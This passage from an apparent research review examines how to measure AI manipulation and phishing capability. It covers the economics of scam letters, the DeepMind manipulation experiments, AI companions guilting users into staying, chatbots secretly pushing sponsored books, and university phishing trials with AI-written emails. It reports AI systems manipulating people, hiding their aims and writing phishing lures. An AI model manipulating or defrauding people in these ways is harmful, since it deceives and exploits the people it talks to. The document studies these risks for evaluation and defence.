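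The team also analysed 583 scam texts and found that appeals to authority and to strong desires, such as the wish for a huge prize, were especially common. This doesn't show that those appeals work, since scammers may copy each other. In 219 usable questionnaire replies, victims and near victims agreed more than non-victims with statements about many kinds of influence, including authority, emotion and commitment. But the techniques that scammers use most did not separate the two groups any better than the rest, which is some reason not to assume that common techniques work best. The researchers concluded that some people are more open to persuasion in general.

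To get closer to actual behaviour, the researchers posted 10,000 simulated prize letters. The eight versions varied in whether they looked official, whether they tried to stir up emotion, and whether the promised prize was large or moderate. Half the envelopes had an explanation of the research on top. The rest had the prize letter on top, and recipients found the explanation only if they opened the letter. Everyone received a questionnaire to send back.

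The researchers got 947 usable replies. The plainest version, with a moderate prize, no official markings and no emotional appeal, drew 148 of them, while the other seven drew 109 to 128 each. These differences were not statistically significant, so an official look did not measurably raise the response. This is only weak evidence against scoring authenticity, because recipients who replied were helping with a study they knew about by then, and nobody paid anything. The letters also differed in their official markings but did not cover the whole range from clumsy to perfect.

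Among people who saw the prize letter first, reported interest in responding was highest when the letter had both the official look and the emotional appeal, or neither. The size of the prize made no difference. Among people who knew from the start that the letter was part of a study, a larger prize did increase interest, mostly in those who had answered a scam before. People who judge an offer calmly may therefore misjudge what would tempt them when it arrives in the post. This is a problem for authenticity panels, because their judges usually know that they are taking part in a test.

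The largest difference was between people who had responded to a scam before, about 15 percent of the sample, and people who had not. Whichever letter they received, previous responders were more interested in the offer and disliked it less. Compliance therefore depends partly on the recipient, and a model's score on the text can't capture that.

The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes two later experiments, with over 500 adults, that examined the terms of the deal in the same kind of letter. The letters were based on 25 solicitations that had deceived victims around Los Angeles. How people weighed the risk against the possible reward mattered most in their decision to respond, and asking for a fee to activate the prize made them less willing. The experiments again measured stated intentions. Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019) reviewed the wider literature in *The Psychology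 of Internet Fraud Victimisation* and found that studies often refer to psychology but make limited use of its established theories and methods, and that researchers have a poor understanding of why some people respond and others don't.

### Why an implausible letter can pay

Fraudsters keep sending letters that most people recognise at once as scams, which would be odd if fraud depended mainly on sounding genuine. The classic example is the advance-fee email, in which a stranger, often supposedly from Nigeria, offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) offers an explanation other than the fraudsters' incompetence.

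Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from costs. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time. Many people who reply will see through the scheme before they pay. They are the fraudster's false positives, targets who cost effort and bring in nothing. Herley writes the expected return as

*E*(*R*) = (*d* · *t* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*) · *N*.

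Here *N* is the number of people in the population and *d* the share who would eventually pay. *G* is the net gain from a person who pays, and *C* the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. The fraudster pursues a fraction *t* of the people who would pay and a fraction *f* of those who wouldn't. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a hundred would pay, the net gain from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay.

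The fraudster can't tell who would pay, but he can use the wording of the email to sort people. A ridiculous story about stolen millions lowers both *t* and *f*. If it puts off sceptics much more than it puts off likely victims, profit rises even though fewer people pay.

As an invented example, suppose a fraudster sends the same number of copies of two letters, and each person who complies pays $2,000.

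| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 8 | 5 |
| Income | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Result if each reply costs $20 to pursue | $4,000 loss | $8,000 gain |
| Result if each reply costs $0.50 to pursue | $15,500 gain | $9,950 gain |

By sending the implausible letter, the fraudster loses three payers, worth $6,000 in total, but avoids 900 conversations. At $20 each, those conversations would have cost $18,000, so putting people off leaves the fraudster $12,000 better off. The plausible letter earns more only if a conversation costs less than about $6.67.

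Herley concedes that a less outlandish letter would almost certainly attract more replies and more people who would eventually pay. The plausible letter in the example does better on both counts and worse only on profit. His argument therefore doesn't show that a clumsy fake is more persuasive than a good one, as people sometimes think, or that authenticity fails to produce compliance. It explains why crude letters could survive even if authenticity does produce compliance. The feature Herley calls an advantage is the far-fetched pretext, which a fraudster could set out in perfect English.

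The argument does cast doubt on two common shortcuts. Researchers can't tell which messages persuade best from which ones criminals send, and early responses can exaggerate differences in final compliance. The plausible letter, for example, gets ten times as many replies but only 1.6 times as many payers. Clicks could exaggerate the difference too, if a convincing email mostly adds people who click but back out when a page asks for their password.

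Herley's limited data show that scam emails often named West Africa, but not that doing so was profitable. In a website's collection of scam emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named some other West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no success rates. It suggests instead that newcomers with little money may send most of these emails because the old format is cheap. Most of them would fail, while a few fraudsters with better stories would take most of the profit.

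Both explanations are consistent with the large number of "Nigerian prince" emails, so counting emails will not show which is right. If a fraudster kept the same staff but told a more believable story, Herley's model predicts that profit would fall, while the rival explanation predicts that it would rise. To test this directly, researchers would have to send out both the usual letter and a more believable one, pursue every reply, and record the hours spent and how many people reached the point of paying. They could stop there without taking any money, but they would still have to deceive people for weeks.

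Herley's model also implies that a modest amount of organised scam-baiting, in which people reply to scammers only to waste their time, should do fraudsters great damage. Scam-baiters add false positives, and in one of his calculations a tenfold fall in the share of real victims cuts the number of victims a fraudster can profitably find by a factor of about 1,000. If fraudsters carried on much as before in the face of such time-wasting, conversation was probably never their main cost.

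### When conversation costs almost nothing

The argument depends on how much labour each scam conversation takes, and a language model reduces that labour. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the labour of persuading people after they reply limits human-run scams. With a language model, one person with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, in any language. The fraudster would no longer need to drive sceptics away and could use subtler stories that many more people might believe.

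This reply uses Herley's own reasoning. He notes that when an attack costs nothing, a fraudster may as well attack everyone, and he limits his analysis to attacks that cost something. In the worked example, cutting the cost per reply from $20 to $0.50 puts the plausible letter ahead. It would stay ahead even if a chatbot persuaded only a tenth as many of the people who replied to each letter as a human would. The plausible letter would then earn $1,100 on average and the implausible one $950.

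It is harder to say how far costs have actually fallen. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automating the whole phishing process cuts its cost by more than 95 percent. The same cut would bring $20 down to $1 or less, well under the break-even price. But their estimate covers finding targets and preparing and sending emails, whereas Herley's cost comes mostly from the correspondence that follows. Herley also points out that after the victim gives in, emptying the bank account means recruiting people to move the money. That expense lowers the profit from each success, but it gives a fraudster no reason to discourage replies.

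Making polished messages easier to write would not have had the same effect. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reports that chatbots help scammers who don't speak English write messages without typos that closely mimic trusted senders. That may matter a lot for a fake bank email. But the sender of an advance-fee letter could always have claimed to be from Portugal with no extra effort. If Herley is right, the sender chose not to because he would have had to answer the extra replies.

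People who were put off by the old scam letters may have the most to lose when scammers can hold conversations cheaply. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar argues that people who felt safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince should now expect more sophisticated cons. That they ignored ridiculous emails is little evidence of how they would respond to a believable one because, if Herley is right, the ridiculous emails were meant to screen them out.

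Schneier and Raghavan's argument therefore restores some of authenticity's value as a measure, but it doesn't support the usual way of scoring it. They say the popular experiment of having ChatGPT write phishing emails and checking whether people click "misses the real risk". They see the danger in a model's ability to keep a conversation going through doubts, jokes and hostile questions until the person sends money. Neither a rating of the opening message nor a click rate would measure that ability. Their article was a forecast and contained no data on scams run by chatbots, but the mass-produced conversations that the FBI describes in investment scams fit it.

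## The case for measuring what people do

The same scam call can work on one person and fail on another. On this view, to measure how well a model manipulates, an evaluator has to let it talk to people and then check whether they believe or do something they otherwise would not have. This requires a comparison group, because some people change their minds or sign petitions without a model prompting them.

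Akbulut and colleagues still consider failed attempts harmful. Someone who tries to guilt a friend into a bad investment has wronged the friend even if the friend says no. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which follows if the friend invests. They measure both. The argument for looking at outcomes is therefore about a model's capacity to manipulate people, and it doesn't depend on failed attempts being harmless.

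Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model under test to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies to participants played by a language model, compared with 30.3 percent of its replies to real people. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in a conversation.

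### The Google DeepMind study

The main study consisted of nine online experiments, one for each pairing of a topic (public policy, finance or health) with a country (the UK, the US or India), with 10,101 participants in total. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over static cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy.

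For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, although keeping the goal hidden is somewhat at odds with that instruction. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and received two requests, one free and one that cost money.

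In the policy experiments, some British participants discussed whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

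Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief in two ways, depending on where a participant started. Someone who started on the opposite side from the model had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who started neutral or on the model's side had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio compares two groups:

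odds ratio = (yes with the model / no with the model) / (yes with the cards / no with the cards).

In finance, 327 participants flipped after talking to the model that was told to manipulate and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. People were a little under twice as likely to flip with the model, at 65 percent compared with 35 percent, because the odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

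In the table, the first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
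| Free request (petition or adviser) | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Request for money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed people's opinions more than their actions. Finance was the only area where it significantly increased the share of people who put money down, from 52 percent with the cards to 62 percent when the model was told to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards it was compared with. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59 percent of the relevant participants in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance, the reverse of the order in the table. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs, while the health cards, which the researchers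 presented as reviews from a focus group, strengthened 58 percent. The health ratios of about 1 therefore mean that the model did about as well as another persuasive source, not that it had no influence.

Safety training may also have limited the model's performance in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. If so, the table understates the model's capacity to manipulate people, just as refusals caused DisElect to understate the capacity of some models.

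Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to agree to the requests. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have thought them harder to influence.

### More manipulative tactics, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge search the policy conversations for eight tactics they call "manipulative cues", including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the researchers told it to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only a goal.

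This large difference in tactics had little effect on the results. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. About 49 percent of opponents flipped with one version and 46 percent with the other, and the shares who donated were 14.7 and 14.6 percent. Across all three topics, telling the model to manipulate significantly increased 3 of the 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health.

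People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so appeals to fear or guilt may not have made people more resistant. The model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

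The study didn't test authenticity, since the model never posed as anyone else and participants knew it was an AI. But the finding is still a reason for caution about judging manipulation from the features of a message. Experts had picked these eight tactics as the most important threats to people's ability to decide for themselves, so there was at least as much reason to expect them to predict manipulation as there is for a lifelike tone. If counting them doesn't predict who succeeds at manipulation, an evaluator can't assume that an authenticity score will predict it without checking the score against outcomes.

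The evidence for this gap between tactics and results has weaknesses. The AI judge was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a harder set, and such errors can hide a real relationship. Labelling was also unreliable in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers labelled manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately with each other, while an AI classifier barely agreed with them. Unreliable labels make a null result less convincing, but they are also a reason not to rely on scores of the text. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals for flipped policy beliefs of 1.64 to 2.69 and 1.43 to 2.35, so the tactics may have helped somewhat.

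A more basic problem is that the outcome measure counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". The two versions had similar results, which suggests that ordinary advocacy produced much of the effect. Adding a third version that openly stated its goal and argued honestly would help separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because any additional success by the manipulative model could then be attributed to manipulation.

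### Influence by a source known to be an AI

If people resist messages they know come from a machine, a model has to pass for human before it can influence them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Most participants believed the label they saw.

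On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with the human label raised it about one point more than those with the AI label, but the difference was not significant. In effect, the labels set the authenticity score of the same text near the maximum for one group and near zero for another, and the text persuaded both groups. However, the confidence interval includes an advantage of up to 2.9 points for the human label, almost a third of the total effect, and older participants responded less well to the AI label.

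Other studies have found a larger penalty. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that seemed to come from health authorities. Both findings are about people's opinions of the messages. In a third study from the survey, participants who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. People may rate a message lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be influenced by it.

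Gallegos and colleagues' messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers corrected factual errors, so the study tested persuasion, not manipulation. The two are harder to separate in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK each discussed politics with one of 19 models, apparently knowing it was an AI. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as framing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

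Many of the facts the models gave people were wrong, and persuading someone with false premises can be manipulation rather than rational persuasion, as it was with the Flavins. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, checkers rated 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the conversations persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive.

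A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models against champion debaters without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace. Participants rated this version 7.5 points more human-like than the faster one, but it shifted opinions by 4.2 points less. An evaluator who ranked the two by how human they seemed would have picked the weaker persuader. The slower version also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, against 37 for the faster one, so the result doesn't show that seeming human makes an AI less persuasive.

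Shoppers can know they are talking to an AI without knowing that it has been told to promote certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers choose a book from it. Of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote them. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results.

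Passing off a sales pitch as impartial advice is a fairly clear case of manipulation. When Salvi and colleagues warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning and labels, so most of the effect didn't depend on hiding the sponsorship. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer people noticed any bias, but only 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book. The chatbot was less effective when its bias was harder to detect, presumably because being subtle limited how much it could promote the books.

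AI companion apps offer a clearer example of manipulation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The replies gave people no good reason to stay and came just after they had decided to leave.

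Even here, the measure of behaviour needs interpreting. De Freitas and colleagues found that anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, kept people in the chat. Someone who stays to complain that the app won't let them leave counts as engaged. The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so tactics that prolong a chat could still drive users away over the following months.

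Learning about a chatbot's aims can protect people much better than learning that it is a chatbot. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky investments. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim, but 3.3 points when on-screen notices named the chatbot's tactics and hidden aim. In terms of truth-default theory, evidence of a harmful motive seems to trigger suspicion much more strongly than an AI label does. The "sponsored" label may have failed because a sponsored book does the reader no harm. The notices in Smith and colleagues' experiment had an unrealistic advantage because they were based on the chatbot's own plan, so the researchers didn't need to detect its tactics or aim.

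These findings suggest that a model may not need to pass for human to influence people in many ways. The exception is fraud in which the false identity is the reason to comply. Schildhorn would not have set out for the bank if the caller had disclosed that it was a computer program imitating Brett. None of these experiments tested whether an imitation of a bank or a relative has to be realistic to work.

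### When opinions are a poor guide to actions

Most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, which are easier to measure than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether opinions predict actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for real petitions, which participants could then sign with their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

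The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 in the second experiment, which compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. One reason may be that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while it won signatures mainly from people who already did.

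These correlations are weaker evidence against using opinions as a measure than they look. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and a range that narrow tends to produce a low correlation whatever the true relationship. But evaluators often have to choose among models that are all fairly good, and the results don't support using opinions as a stand-in for compliance in that situation.

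The strategies included emotional appeals and warnings about future regret, which are closer to manipulation than a list of facts. The strategies had similar success, which fits the DeepMind finding that the choice of tactics often matters less than one would expect. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

### Volunteers, small stakes and fraud

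These experiments are least like fraud in how they get people's attention. Their participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and in the DeepMind study they had to complete five exchanges. The target of a scam can delete the email after reading the subject line. The experiments measure what happens once a model has someone's attention and leave out the stage at which a clumsy imitation is most likely to fail, so they could make authenticity seem less important than it is.

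The small stakes are harder to interpret. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised giving to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People may give away pennies because they don't much care about them, in which case the result exaggerates what the AI could do with larger sums. But scam victims can also fear what will happen if they don't pay. The Flavins thought they were keeping their grandson out of jail, and no experiment with a £1 bonus can create that kind of pressure. These studies therefore can't show whether laboratory results overstate or understate how well AI would persuade people in a real fraud.

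Researchers cannot ethically raise the stakes to the point of real harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider harming participants indefensible, so they used small losses as a sign of what might happen with larger ones. Testing whether people hand over their savings would require either real victims or an elaborate deception that stopped just before the payment. Critics of outcome measures can fairly say that these tests also observe a substitute for larger losses. Small losses are still a closer substitute than a panel's ratings, because participants have at least given something up.

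Akbulut and colleagues studied the model as the manipulator and left out its use as a tool for producing deceptive content, such as a fraudster's emails from a "bank". For the question of authenticity, this is the study's most serious limitation. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether models that sound more authentic get more people to comply. It makes a strong case for measuring outcomes, but it doesn't report the outcomes needed to evaluate phishing.

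### Safety frameworks and EU rules

Google DeepMind already uses such tests as the basis for evaluating its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, according to its March announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). The company has also added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

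King presents the study's methods as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world" but adds that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution deserves more weight than the claim. A model that gets 62 percent of people to stake a small bonus has shown some ability to influence them, but no one has established what result in such a test would correspond to severe harm.

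European rules also emphasize outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. A high authenticity score alone would not meet such a definition. A laboratory experiment wouldn't either, because an ethical one can't cause significant harm, so developers have to extrapolate from small effects to large ones.

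Akbulut and colleagues think outcomes are too narrow a basis for testing a model before its release, when its behaviour is the main thing evaluators can reliably observe. They had hoped that counting manipulative tactics might be an easy way to predict outcomes, but their results do not support this. DeepMind's capability level covers only "direct human-AI interactions", so it could leave out a phishing email written by a model, since the recipient may never interact with the model.

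## Does more authentic wording raise compliance?

Researchers have studied the effect of more authentic wording and design in laboratories and workplaces. In laboratory studies, people look at emails and say how genuine they seem. These studies often find that a more authentic design raises trust. In workplace experiments, researchers send staff fake phishing emails among their real ones and count the clicks. These experiments mostly find little difference between emails by AI and emails by competent human writers.

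### Four kinds of email at one university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest workplace comparison. The researchers sent fake phishing emails to 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training. Some staff received generic phishing emails, and others received spear phishing emails, which are tailored to each recipient. AI wrote half of the generic emails and most of the tailored ones, and people wrote the rest.

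The generic human email, taken from a template the university had used in earlier training, asked staff to change their password for a file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote three candidates for the generic AI email, and the researchers chose an invitation to a survey about communication within the university. For the AI spear phishing, an automated program searched the web for each address, and language models used the results to build a profile and write a matching email, often about a conference or a collaboration. For the human spear phishing, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

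| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Spear phishing, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give the third rate as 10.0 percent, which is the number of clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. For the other three groups they divide by emails delivered, and doing the same here gives 10.4 percent.

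For the question of wording, the important comparison is between the two generic emails. The AI email did slightly worse, by 3.75 − 4.12 = −0.37 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is each email's click rate and *n* the number delivered. Here it comes to 0.64 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +0.9 points. This rules out a large advantage for the AI email. It doesn't rule out a modest one, because 0.9 points on a base of 4.1 percent would still be a fifth more clicks.

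### Why the generic emails are a poor test of wording

The two generic emails differed in much more than their wording. The human email asked for a new password by a deadline, while the AI email asked for two minutes of feedback in either of two languages. If the AI email was better written but a survey is a weaker reason to click than a password problem, the two effects could have cancelled out. The difference in requests could also have favoured the AI email. Staff had already received two password emails in the university's 2024 exercises, with click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent, so some may have recognised the human email as another exercise. In that case the AI email should have had an advantage, but it got no more clicks.

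No one measured beforehand which of the two emails seemed more genuine. The comparison is between two authors, so it tests authenticity only if we assume that GPT-4o's email was more authentic.

All staff also knew an exercise was coming. A briefing required by the university told them to delete suspicious emails and linked to material on how to spot phishing. This probably lowered every click rate. It might also have made flaws in the wording matter more than usual, since people who expect a fake have a reason to read closely.

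The comparison of generic with tailored emails has a different problem, because only people with some public information online could receive tailored emails, while most recipients of the generic ones had none. Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles. Their appendix reports those recipients' results separately.

| Recipients | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a human | Spear phishing, by AI |
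|---|---|---|---|
| With a public profile | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Without a public profile | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | None sent |

Among people with a profile, the AI email did better than the human one by 1.9 points. With so few clicks, the interval is wide, from −2.1 to +5.8, so this is no evidence that AI wording helps. But it shows that the AI email's small deficit in the full sample is weak evidence of a real difference.

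Among people with a public profile, AI spear phishing had a click rate of 10.4 percent, about 1.8 times the 5.9 percent for the two generic emails combined. This like-for-like gain is smaller than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report, but it is still substantial. The spear phishing used small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware: a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to filter web pages, DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters to write the profiles, and Phi-4, also with 14 billion, to choose a sender and write the email. GPT-4o, a much more capable model, wrote only a generic email. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so we can infer little from the click rates about what a current model could achieve.

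Results within the spear phishing group suggest that fluency didn't limit these models. People with little or a moderate amount of public information clicked on 12.7 and 12.1 percent of the tailored emails, but people with the most information clicked on only 6.3 percent, even though the same model wrote to all of them. Czybik and colleagues found that longer profiles led the model to paraphrase more and to stray from the facts about the person. For the generic emails, with AI and human versions combined, people with the least and the most information each clicked on 10 of 183, which gives no sign that people with a large online presence are more careful. The numbers are small, but they fit the view that the tailored emails lost clicks because they were less relevant, not because they were worse written.

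The human spear phisher had access to the same information and used the same sender identities, yet got more than twice the AI's click rate. With 99 emails, the human's true click rate could be from about 17 to 34 percent, which is still well above the AI's. The human chose both the topics and the wording, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the advantage came from sounding more like a colleague or from better judging what a colleague would write about.

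Czybik and colleagues used authenticity ratings to choose the model that would write the tailored emails. Ten volunteers rated samples from several models for plausibility, tone and fit with the recipient, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers then sent out only the top-rated model's emails. If they had also sent some by the other models, they could have checked whether the ratings predicted clicks.

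### The same story from two writers

Giving two writers the same story is a better way to isolate wording. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) did this in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, with 9,129 employees of a large American public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from identical instructions. In one, a supervisor asked for information about professional development. Another offered eyewear for a coming solar eclipse, and the third offered a job. The researchers then edited the human versions slightly so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, without changing the writing style. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, as if a criminal had taken over an employee's account, so recipients could not spot any of them by an odd address.

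| Story | Human-written | AI-written | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | −0.3 (−3.3 to +2.6) |
| Eclipse eyewear | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | +3.7 (+1.7 to +5.7) |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | +0.4 (−1.1 to +1.9) |

Two of the three stories got almost the same response whichever writer produced them. The eclipse email is an exception that a defender of authenticity scores can fairly cite. The AI version got over 50 percent more clicks and led more people to enter data on the linked page, 4.2 percent compared with 2.5.

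Part of the gap arose before anyone read the body of the email, because 40 percent of recipients opened the AI version and only 36 percent opened the human one. Among those who opened the email, 26 percent clicked in the AI version and 18 percent in the human one, so something in the body probably helped too. It is hard to tell whether that was greater authenticity, because nobody rated the emails for it. The AI version may have explained the offer more clearly or put the link in a better place.

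Each writer also produced only one email for each story. With thousands of recipients, each email's click rate is precise, but it isn't enough to predict how the same writer's next email would do. The eclipse result would look the same if the professional had just written an unusually weak email. The job offer points to the same limitation, since more people opened the human version (55 percent, against 47 percent for the AI version) but the click rates hardly differed.

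Other field comparisons are also mixed. Czybik and colleagues report that Weinz and co-authors sent phishing emails to 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, and that AI-written messages did better than traditional ones in some cases. Click rates passed 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies. According to *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the AI messages using public information about each organisation. An advantage could therefore come from a better-informed story as well as from better prose. Czybik and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Heiding and co-authors with 112 participants. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44 percent, while emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques had rates of up to 79 percent.

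Comparisons of "AI phishing" with "traditional phishing" are easy to misread because they can mix the effect of AI authorship with the effect of tailoring. Chen and colleagues quote an industry figure of up to 54 percent for AI-enabled campaigns against roughly 12 percent for traditional ones. Someone could get a similar-looking result from the Braunschweig experiment by comparing AI spear phishing (10.4 percent) with the generic human email (4.1 percent). But in that experiment, AI had no measurable advantage when both emails were generic, and the human-written email did much better when both were tailored.

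### Good prose against good prose

All these comparisons used competent human writers, so they can't show how much clumsy wording lowers compliance. Bethany and colleagues deliberately chose a professional to represent the upper end of human ability. The experiments suggest that a language model has little advantage over a skilled writer, but a fraudster who writes poorly in the victim's language could still gain a lot from using one.

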